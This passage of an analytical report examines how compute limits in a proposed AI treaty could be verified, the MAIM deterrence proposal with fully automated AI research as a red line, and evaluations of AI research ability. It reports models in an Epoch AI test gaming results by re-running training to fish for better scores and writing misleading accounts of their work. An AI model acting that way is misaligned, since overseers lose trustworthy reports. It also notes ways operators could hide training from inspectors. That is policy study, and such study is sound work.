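| Commission, if the answers stay private | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Commission, if the answers are publicly accessible | 3 × 10^22 | No |
| Erben and colleagues, if the model in training wrote the answers | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Erben and colleagues, if another model wrote them and others could reuse them | 3 × 10^22 | No |
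| Draft treaty, if the model in training wrote the answers | Probably 1.3 × 10^23 | Probably yes |
| Draft treaty, if another model wrote them earlier | Unclear | Unclear |

The chips do the same amount of work in every row. Under the Commission's rule, the developer could bring the total below the limit by posting the answers online, which would hardly make the model safer and might help other developers train theirs. That is tolerable in a law that requires paperwork, where the Commission also accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. If exceeding a FLOP limit could trigger the use of force, the drafters would need to specify in the text whether publishing the answers lowers the total. Even then, an outside government would have to know who wrote the training data, when they wrote it, and whether anyone had published it.

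A broad rule would also create a problem for operators of ordinary AI services. If a treaty counted all synthetic data as part of training, an operator could find that its past output had become part of someone else's training run, though it had no way to know this when it answered the requests.

### Ways to check what the chips are doing

The draft treaty would require members to accept continuous checks at declared sites, rather than relying on outside observation. Scher and colleagues list several methods for these checks without choosing among them. In November 2025 they called research on AI verification "nascent".

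| Method | What it can establish | Maturity by late 2026 | What inspectors need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow links between chips | That conventional large-scale training is impractical | The hardware exists, but new training methods weaken the limit | Control over the cabling |
| Power, heat and network measurements | Whether chips are busy, and perhaps the pattern of their work | Sensors exist, but they provide only clues | Sensors on site for most of the detail |
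| Re-running declared work | Whether a sample of the work matches its description | Possible in principle, but hard to make exact | Logs, code, data and weights |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Whether anyone has moved, rewired or switched on equipment | Routine in nuclear inspections | Permission to enter |
| On-chip mechanisms | What a chip has been doing, with a way to disable it | Robust versions probably still years away | New or modified chips |

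The simplest idea is to limit network bandwidth. With the algorithms of 2025, training needed far more bandwidth than inference, so inspectors could require slow cables that would let a site serve users but not train a large model in the usual way. However, Covenant-72B's participants have since trained a sizeable model over internet connections. Reinforcement learning is also hard to prevent this way, because a site that only generates answers can contribute to training over modest links. Slow cables would still seriously hinder a conventional training run, which may be the fastest way to break the agreement.

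Measurements of power use and network traffic might help distinguish training from serving users. Chips in conventional training pause together to exchange updates, whereas demand from users rises and falls with the time of day. An operator could hide the difference with batteries or unnecessary calculations, and running both kinds of work at one site would obscure it even if the operator weren't trying to hide anything. Scher and colleagues expect measurements from a site's perimeter to give "some clues" but not reasonable assurance.

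A more ambitious check is to re-run some of the work. The operator declares what each chip did, and inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs to see whether they get the same results. The results may differ even if the operator is honest. Gholipour and colleagues note that the software used to generate answers and the software used for training can assign different probabilities to the same words, even with identical weights, because they do the arithmetic slightly differently. Inspectors would have to allow some mismatch, and a dishonest operator could try to hide cheating within that margin. Repeating declared jobs also can't expose undeclared ones unless inspectors can account for all of a chip's time. That is difficult on shared chips. According to Erben and colleagues, the usual measure of utilisation can't separate a training job from an inference job on the same chip.

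Among verification methods, inspectors and cameras have the best record. The International Atomic Energy Agency operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. In a data centre, a seal can show that nobody has replaced a slow cable with a fast one, but not whether a chip is updating a model's weights, so inspectors would have to combine seals with other methods.

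On-chip mechanisms could in theory do most of this remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that versions able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They had seen little progress since then and thought these versions were still about two to five years away, which would mean late 2027 at the earliest. They were more hopeful about modifying existing chips, which they thought could be done in one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

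If none of this gives enough assurance, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off. This is much easier to verify than what kind of work the chips are doing, and a government could even check it from outside, because an idle data centre uses little power and soon cools down. But a trigger for a strike based on whether a site was running at all would cover every chatbot, translation service and medical model it hosted.

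A state contemplating a strike would usually be unable to use the methods in the table, because the site's owner would have refused inspection. It could still use satellite images, thermal images, intercepted messages, informants and hacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one method in a wider toolkit. An informant in the right team could reveal whether the site was training a model. So could a hacker who reached the system that assigns jobs to chips, although a government with that much access might be able to stop the run without bombing anything. Any evidence could soon be out of date, because a site can finish a training run one day and serve customers the next, using the same chips and giving off about the same heat.

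### A site that trains nothing large

All these methods are meant to find training, but AI systems that do AI research, for example by reading results, writing code and planning experiments, are mostly doing inference. A site could do a great deal of this research without a single large training run, even though a limit on training is partly meant to prevent what such research could lead to. Whether the research should be the red line is a separate question.

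By a rough estimate, one H100-equivalent could run about ten AI researchers, and one per cent of Abilene could run about 100,000. This assumes, for illustration, that the researchers run on a model with 100 billion weights, that each produces 50 tokens a second, and that the chips reach a tenth of their theoretical speed while generating text. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents (systems, such as these researchers, that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

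Some of the researchers' experiments would need to be training runs. Another one per cent of Abilene could complete a run of 9 × 10^21 FLOP roughly every 15 minutes, or nearly a hundred a day. Each would be just below the size that needs approval under the draft treaty. Inspectors at a declared site might well ask what all these small runs were for, but an analyst with a satellite image would not know about them.

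The treaty's restrictions on research could still forbid the work, but enforcing them would mean finding out what the models were writing about. Some AI companies already scan their users' requests for signs of weapons development. Scher and colleagues are unsure how thorough that scanning is, or whether it would remain reliable as models improved. They consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. Their draft could concentrate on training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence by their own work. They warned that monitoring would become harder, perhaps impossible, if capabilities kept advancing before an agreement took effect, and much stronger models have since appeared.

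A government could respond by extending its trigger to inference used for AI research. It would then need to read the models' work, or have a source who could, because 100,000 AI agents improving a training method use the same chips and give off the same heat as 100,000 preparing tax returns.

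## Fully automated AI research as the line

The best-known proposal to make AI research itself the trigger appeared in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It set out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the regime of threatened sabotage that Abecassis criticised. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that states that felt threatened would sabotage their rivals' AI projects anyway, and that governments could make the result more stable by planning for it.

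Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. A state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons good enough to disarm its nuclear rivals. An American promise to use the technology peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. If the developer lost control of the system, even its allies would be in danger. Other governments would therefore see the project as a threat to their survival and want to stop it while they still could.

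### From espionage to a strike

The response begins with espionage, since a state has to know what its rival is doing. Next come covert sabotage (such as degrading a training run), open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. The last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis, in his critique for MIRI, notes that escalating in steps gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

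*Superintelligence Strategy* treats strikes as a last resort. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article by the same authors that TIME published in the same week as the paper, describes sabotage in the form of cyberattacks on data centres. The paper also calls for states to build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer civilians, and to find ways of telling dangerous projects from sites that only run consumer services. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold discusses both ideas in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

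How often the ladder would end in a strike depends on how well the lower steps work. Abecassis doubts that they would do more than cause delay. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to a saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours this kind of deterrence but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation it calls dangerously unstable.

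### The example red line

Hendrycks's example of a red line is "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". The paper calls this an "intelligence recursion", because each generation of AI would build the next. He expects that it would take months and that a rival could detect and sabotage it.

A TIME article by the same authors draws the line differently. In it, the United States threatens sabotage when China reaches the "cusp of recursively-improving superintelligence". That could be before any fleet is at work, so acting then would mean acting on a forecast. The article also says that any "destabilizing AI project" should provoke retaliation.

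The paper singles out an activity because of its effect on relative power. In a reply posted under an article by two critics, someone who apparently worked on the paper explains that a state is in danger when its rival's AI is far ahead of its own, however good either one is. Suppose two countries are six months apart and progressing steadily. If the leader automates its research and progresses ten times as fast, it will make five years of progress at the old rate in the next six months. Automation can therefore turn a tolerable lead into an overwhelming one, which is why the commenter treats an attempt at recursion as a bid for dominance.

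A FLOP count doesn't show whether AI research is fully automated, since a very large training run may only help a country catch up, and running many automated researchers may not require a large training run. "Fully automated" also keeps its meaning as training becomes more efficient. Hendrycks and Khoja add that threats against especially risky methods would encourage developers to choose safer ones.

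The word "thousands" narrows the line less than it seems to. The earlier rough estimate was ten AI researchers per H100-equivalent, so 5,000 of them would need about 500 chips. Their experiments would need more, but the researchers themselves could run outside the giant data centres that analysts watch.

### How close laboratories have come

Many arrangements lie between an AI that suggests a line of code and one that replaces the research staff. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, divides them into five levels.

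| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic assistance | Helps with individual steps | Direct and carry out the work |
| 2. Partial automation | Carries out set procedures | Write the procedures and handle exceptions |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Manages and adapts routine work | Approve the decisions that matter |
| 4. High autonomy | Plans, runs and repeats experiments | Set the goals and limits |
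| 5. Full autonomy | Also chooses research goals and coordinates the stages | Give no routine direction |

The red line seems to fall at level 5, although a fleet at level 4 might also qualify, depending on how strictly one reads "fully". The levels differ mainly in who chooses the goals. At level 4, a person might write "make the next model better at mathematics" and leave the rest to the AI. At level 5, the AI would choose that goal too. A foreign intelligence service might need to see that one instruction to tell the levels apart.

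Nine of the people who built ZGCM-1 rated their own work in 11 categories. The ratings ranged from level 2 to level 4 depending on the task, so the project as a whole had no single level.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects figures that Anthropic has published about its own research. Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26% of the work and at least collaborates on more than 90% of it, but is not fully autonomous in any part the company measured. By its own account, then, Anthropic was some way short of the red line. OpenAI publishes how often its AI agents succeed at each type of research task, which indicates what they can do but not how much of the work they do unsupervised.

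The 26% is an average, so it might be spread thinly over every project or include every task in a few. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* therefore recommends that companies report automation for each type of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. A California state agency has recommended requiring similar reports.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark scores may not reflect how much research AI does. It proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and the share of the research budget spent on capital. A foreign government might estimate the budget from company accounts. But the capital share would also rise if a company bought more chips, and only someone inside the company could report how researchers spend their time.

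From outside, each step on the scale looks much like the next, because the chips do the same sort of work at every level. The most recognisable signs would probably involve people, such as researchers losing their jobs or an employee reporting that nobody reviews the experiments any more, but both could happen at level 4.

The gain in speed isn't spread evenly along the scale. Suppose that AI does its share of the work, f, a hundred times as fast as people, who do the rest at their usual pace. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

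1 / ((1 − f) + f/100)

Suppose AI does research tasks a hundred times as fast as people, a figure invented for illustration. Ignoring the wait for experiments to finish, research would go about twice as fast with half the work automated, nine times as fast at 90%, fifty times at 99%, and a hundred times at 100%. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, which is an argument for putting the line at full automation. But a laboratory that kept people on the last 1% of the work would have half the maximum speed and could truthfully say that its research was not fully automated.

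### Too late, too gradual and too hard to see

Abecassis objects that a government waiting for thousands of automated researchers would be reacting at the last possible moment, because an acceptable use, such as writing software autonomously, is so close to a decisive one, such as building a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, leaving plenty of time to disrupt it. If that proves wrong, they say, the transparency measures that MAIM encourages could support earlier red lines.

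Those months help only if the rival notices early. If a recursion takes six months and a foreign intelligence service needs four to establish that it is happening, only two remain for the whole escalation ladder. Oscar Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a slow recursion poses a different problem, because the leader might never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. The red line works best at speeds in between, when the rival has both time to react and a reason to.

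Abecassis also expects "salami slicing", in which a state approaches the line in steps too small to justify an attack. If a laboratory goes from 26% to 30% AI-led work, that would not justify a war, and neither would the next four-point increase. Delaney agrees that even automated research is a fuzzy and continuous threshold, but argues that a rival can respond to small steps with small acts of sabotage to show where its limits are. This makes sense for the lower steps of the escalation ladder but less for a military strike, which can't be scaled down to match a small step.

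One could move the line earlier, to the point where a developer creates the capabilities needed for automated research. Abecassis considers this and finds that it would cover far too much, since AI models tend to improve at many things together. A company that builds a better programming model for ordinary customers also gets a better AI researcher, even if it didn't intend to. Defenders of MAIM can answer that their red line concerns how a state uses its AI, not general progress. That answers the objection, but it returns the line to the late point that Abecassis originally criticized.

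According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis's remaining objection is that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see, and it could see the activity only after the threat had secured inspections. It could threaten other targets to get its inspectors in, but governments have good reason to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think espionage is enough to start with, since security at most laboratories is so lax that a well-resourced state can find out what they are doing. Inspections could follow later. This avoids the circularity as long as security stays poor.

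Arnold doubts that even good access would lead analysts to the right conclusion in time. Chips, computation and data centres are the easiest to track, but progress may come from new algorithms, model designs or ways of using data. DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, surprised senior officials in two administrations. A Chinese intelligence service would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories, while an American one would face a closed system and might encounter false information meant to understate China's progress. Spying is also dangerous because the information needed to judge a rival's project is useful for copying it.

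Arnold gives an example of a false alarm in which American analysts notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. He also describes how the fear of missing a real violation could escalate, as each government might decide to attack first because it believed the other was about to do so for the same reason.

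Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers are real but argue that the race for superintelligence would produce them with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of MAIM against having no plan, but it doesn't make the red line easier to apply, because a government would still have the same incomplete intelligence.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, lists seven conditions that made MAD effective. Both sides knew which act would bring retaliation, could see missiles coming and could tell who had fired them. Enough weapons would survive to strike back, and the counterattack would almost certainly succeed. Nuclear weapons were hard to lose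 control of, and everyone understood the arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney find each condition absent or doubtful for AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the comparison with MAD was only meant to help explain MAIM. MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on acting beforehand, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. A state therefore doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, and sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it.

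This deals with several of the seven conditions, but a state that acts beforehand still has to know what to look for and be able to see it. The comparison with Iran doesn't remove that difficulty because, as Wildeford and Delaney note, the red line for countries without an accepted right to nuclear weapons is building them, which is also fairly clear and visible.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to explain why waiting was safer in the nuclear case. A state gains from a nuclear first strike only if the prize is worth more than

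V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and I is the loss from making the attempt. If D is 100 and I is 10, the prize must be worth more than 120 when the chance of success is 50%, and more than 1,000 when it is 10%. Credible retaliation therefore makes a first strike unattractive. In the model's race to AGI, a leader that keeps control of its AI has no retaliation to fear, so the prize does not have to be worth more to make up for that risk. Anyone who accepts the model has a reason to stop the leader early, and the timing of the attack then matters far more than it did under MAD.

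Within days of the paper's publication, three analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the US government, wrote that they found the threat hard to believe (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*). Mazarr later summarised their argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to start. The three analysts expected each side to study the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

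The RAND analysts also argued that the threat gives a state little reason to stop, because a government that halts its project loses roughly what it would lose in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the state continues. The state would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would slow the work, and its refusal to negotiate would make its intentions clearer.

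Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed the American project by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The estimate includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, so the chance of a physical strike must be lower.

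### Precise lines and ambiguous ones

Hendrycks and Khoja's most general reply to their critics is that deterrence does not need a precise line announced in advance. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also routinely use words such as "reasonable" without defining them exactly. Tax law largely avoids such words, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider it particularly fragile, presumably because exact rules leave loopholes.

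The opposing view is that a vague line tempts a rival to test how far it can go and makes it easy for governments to misread each other. The examples in this dispute mix two kinds of ambiguity. A government can be vague about where the line is or about what it will do if a rival crosses it.

| Example | The line | The response |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | Clear | Deliberately vague |
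| Cyberattack on American infrastructure | Vague about the amount of damage | Vague, possibly nuclear |
| "Reasonable" in law | Vague until a court decides | Mostly known in advance |
| Russian aircraft in NATO airspace | Vague | Fairly clear: NATO may shoot them down |
| Automated AI research under MAIM | Vague and hard to observe | A known ladder, with no fixed top step |

The Taiwan case supports ambiguity only about how a state would respond if a line were crossed. The line itself is clear, so American vagueness about the response can make China cautious without confusing it about what is forbidden.

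The cyber example supports a vague line, but countries lose very little by staying well away from that line, because no government needs to damage the American grid even slightly in its normal business. AI companies, by contrast, have commercial reasons to automate more of their research, so they will want to go as close to the line as they safely can.

The same example also creates a problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project, one of the lower steps on MAIM's escalation ladder, might qualify. The ambiguity that helps protect the power grid could also deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

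"Reasonable" works in law because a court hears both sides before deciding what the word requires, and earlier cases give some idea of the answer. But a state that felt threatened would decide alone, and probably in a hurry, whether a laboratory had automated too much of its research. A vague standard still has an advantage over a very exact one, which is easier to evade. If the rule were that a person must approve every experiment, one employee could approve thousands a day without reading them. Those approvals would not satisfy a vaguer rule requiring people to direct the research in a meaningful way.

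Delaney uses the example of Russian jets and drones. Nobody has settled exactly what one must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but he thinks Russia is still more careful than it would be if incursions always went unpunished. This is good evidence that a vague line can deter to some extent. However, Russia keeps testing that line, and governments can absorb the loss of a drone more easily than the bombing of a data centre.

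Hendrycks and Khoja write that if everything else fails, states can use early acts of sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. This works only if the rival recognises the signal. It would not recognise one in covert sabotage that looks like a software fault, and it might mistake an open attack for the start of a war. Anonymous sabotage may be able to deter a rival, but it is a poor way to explain a red line.

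Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a line can be too vague, and say that "AGI" as a threshold would not usefully shape a rival's expectations. The disagreement is therefore about how vague a line can be, which depends on the threatened response. A line that emerges from talks and minor clashes may be good enough for sabotage, since a mistake might delay training by a few weeks. But a mistaken strike could kill people and start a war, and in none of the examples did a vague line work safely when the first response was that severe.

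### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, Mazarr says he thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and that many of its benefits will take years to become usable products or weapons. If so, no single moment will let one country dominate the rest, and there will be no proper place to draw a red line.

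He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect its infrastructure and population against AI-enabled attacks. He calls this strategy Resilient Equilibrium. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

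Mazarr and Hendrycks disagree mainly about whether automated research would break the pattern of small steps. Mazarr concedes that leaders might feel pressure to attack if a single profound threshold did appear, and a recursion is the obvious candidate. He also accepts that leaders act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. In early 2026 he saw little sign that either government expected a sudden shift in power.

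The leading country could also reassure the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines ways for the United States to do this, including diplomacy, rules for AI behavior that respect other countries' sovereignty, and hardware that prevents certain capabilities. Delaney considers a rule requiring American AI to refuse to help overthrow a foreign government, but he doubts that such promises could bind a country once it was powerful enough to ignore outside pressure.

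Mazarr's advice and MAIM conflict over fortification, which is visible from space. Mazarr would conceal, disperse and fortify AI sites so that nobody could expect to gain from attacking them. Hendrycks and Khoja treat fortification as a warning sign, and write that a rival would confirm its belligerent intentions if it hardened its project and rejected demands for transparency. The reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that a state could threaten to attack a project that tried to build a large underground data centre. Analysts could detect such a data centre far more easily than automated research, but a country that followed Mazarr's advice for purely defensive reasons might also build one.

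## Tests of what a finished model can do

A government unsure how a rival laboratory does its research could try to find out what the laboratory's models can do. Companies and non-profits publish new test results every few weeks. In autumn 2026, researchers published several careful tests of how close AI is to doing AI research by itself. Someone who read only one of them could conclude that AI was months away from doing so or nowhere near it, depending on which one they read.

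### From a test score to a risk threshold

Testers give a model a set of tasks, usually with tools such as a programming environment and a limit on time or computation. They score the results with a program when possible and otherwise rely on human judgement. A score means little by itself, so testers often pay experts to try the same tasks under the same conditions.

A developer's risk threshold is a level of capability at which the company has committed to act, such as by tightening security or adding safeguards. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all track automated AI research in their safety policies.

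*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two-part threshold in Anthropic's policy of July 2026. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much, and if it is plausible that the cause is AI's own work rather than, for example, more chips.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two levels for how much a model can contribute to AI research. A model reaches the lower level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches the higher level if it is in effect a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. The September 2025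 version of Google DeepMind's framework also had two levels. The first was AI that has substantially accelerated progress, and the second was AI that can do all the work of any Google team that is trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

Several of these thresholds concern the pace of a company's research, which nobody can measure by testing a model alone. The superhuman scientist and replaceable Google team thresholds instead describe what a model can do, and they come closest to the fully automated research that would be the red line under MAIM.

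### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own line

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

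METR then spent months examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the inquiry, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

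On Monday 9 November, Anthropic published the system card, a document on testing and safety, for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On Tuesday it said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

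A foreign government using Anthropic's threshold as its trigger would have concluded on Monday that the threshold had not been met and on Tuesday that it had, though nothing in the laboratory need have changed overnight. Tuesday's conclusion would also have rested on a forecast. The critical value of two is in the middle of METR's range, so even the outsiders with the best access could not say with confidence which side of the threshold the company was on.

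A model can cross an early-warning threshold while still posing little risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. An early warning is supposed to come before the danger, and if it comes too soon, the company has only taken some unnecessary precautions. A military strike at the same point would destroy a project that its owner and its outside reviewer both considered low-risk.

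### Results that point in different directions

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and would reach a working month of 167 hours in about nine and a half months if the trend held. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

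METR also tested models on tasks that depend more on judgement. It had them design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

TasteVal tests a skill between those two, that of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research problems with no published solutions. The model under test proposes experiments, and a fixed coding agent carries them out on a single H100, so the model's programming ability hardly matters. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or five days. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to attempt the problems under the same conditions.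 They used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

Their main measure is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = chip time the expert needed to reach a score / chip time the model needed to reach it

If the expert took 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. Even within this one study, whether there has been a sudden change depends on the measure. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But if one ignores chip time and considers only the quality of the final result, progress has not accelerated, and the doubling time is 14.6 months.

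*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test, in which Epoch AI gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

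Both models also wrote misleading accounts of their work. When they made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Epoch AI's staff had to check every result by hand. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not match the paper either, even though it was probably in their training data.

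| Test | Best AI result | Compared with people | Automated research looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, checkable tasks | 27 hours, at 50% success | Usually equal or better | Close |
| METR, designing tests of AI | None useful | Worse | Distant |
| TasteVal, choosing experiments | 2.3 times the efficiency of the best expert | Better | Close, for part of the work |
| Epoch AI, inventing a method | 15% of the human gain | Much worse | Distant |

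Other results from the second half of 2026 mostly fit the rows that are less promising for automating research. In Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), *TASTE*, Fable 5 had to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimate for another human researcher was 77%. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with what human researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models were better at finding the general directions than at turning them into concrete approaches. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

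### Why the verdicts differ

The models do best where someone else has defined the problem and supplied a way to score answers. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but a drop is what one would expect, and real research seldom comes with a ready-made way to score answers.

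The other obvious difference is invention, but the evidence that models are worse at it than people is weaker than it looks. Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions had one either: 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts, and 8% altered a known part. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much. Epoch AI allowed far more computation, but it compared the models with a single method that was good enough to become a paper. Many human projects fail too, but tests don't use those as the standard. Both companies have also released stronger models since.

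AI may not have to invent anything for research to speed up dangerously. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, so a company can apparently double its pace with models that still do badly on tests of judgement. That estimate led some forecasters to change their predictions substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones.

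Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite view from data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. Extrapolating METR's chart to 1 September gives tasks of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold. The 26.7-hour figure is Naam's reconstruction from a different index of capability, and, as Naam discusses, some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Naam also complains, with some justification, that Anthropic has not published comparable data.

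None of these studies is obviously careless, and a reasonable analyst could give more weight to either group. Such disagreement is normal in science, but in a cabinet meeting about a strike it would allow ministers who had already made up their minds to pick the test results that supported their view.

### How much a score can settle

Test results are available only after training, and careful review takes longer still. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 113 days later, slightly longer than the doubling time METR found for horizons. If an agency waited for such a review, the model's owner might already have replaced the model by then.

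The results are also imprecise. The top of TasteVal's interval for Opus 5.5 is 3.8 times the bottom, which is nearly six months of progress at a doubling every three months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in March 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the doubling time METR had estimated that January, the interval covers more than 15 months of progress. If a treaty had drawn its line at 24 hours, this estimate could not have established which side the model was on. The doubling time itself depended on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 131 days for models since 2023, while the earlier set of tasks had given 165.

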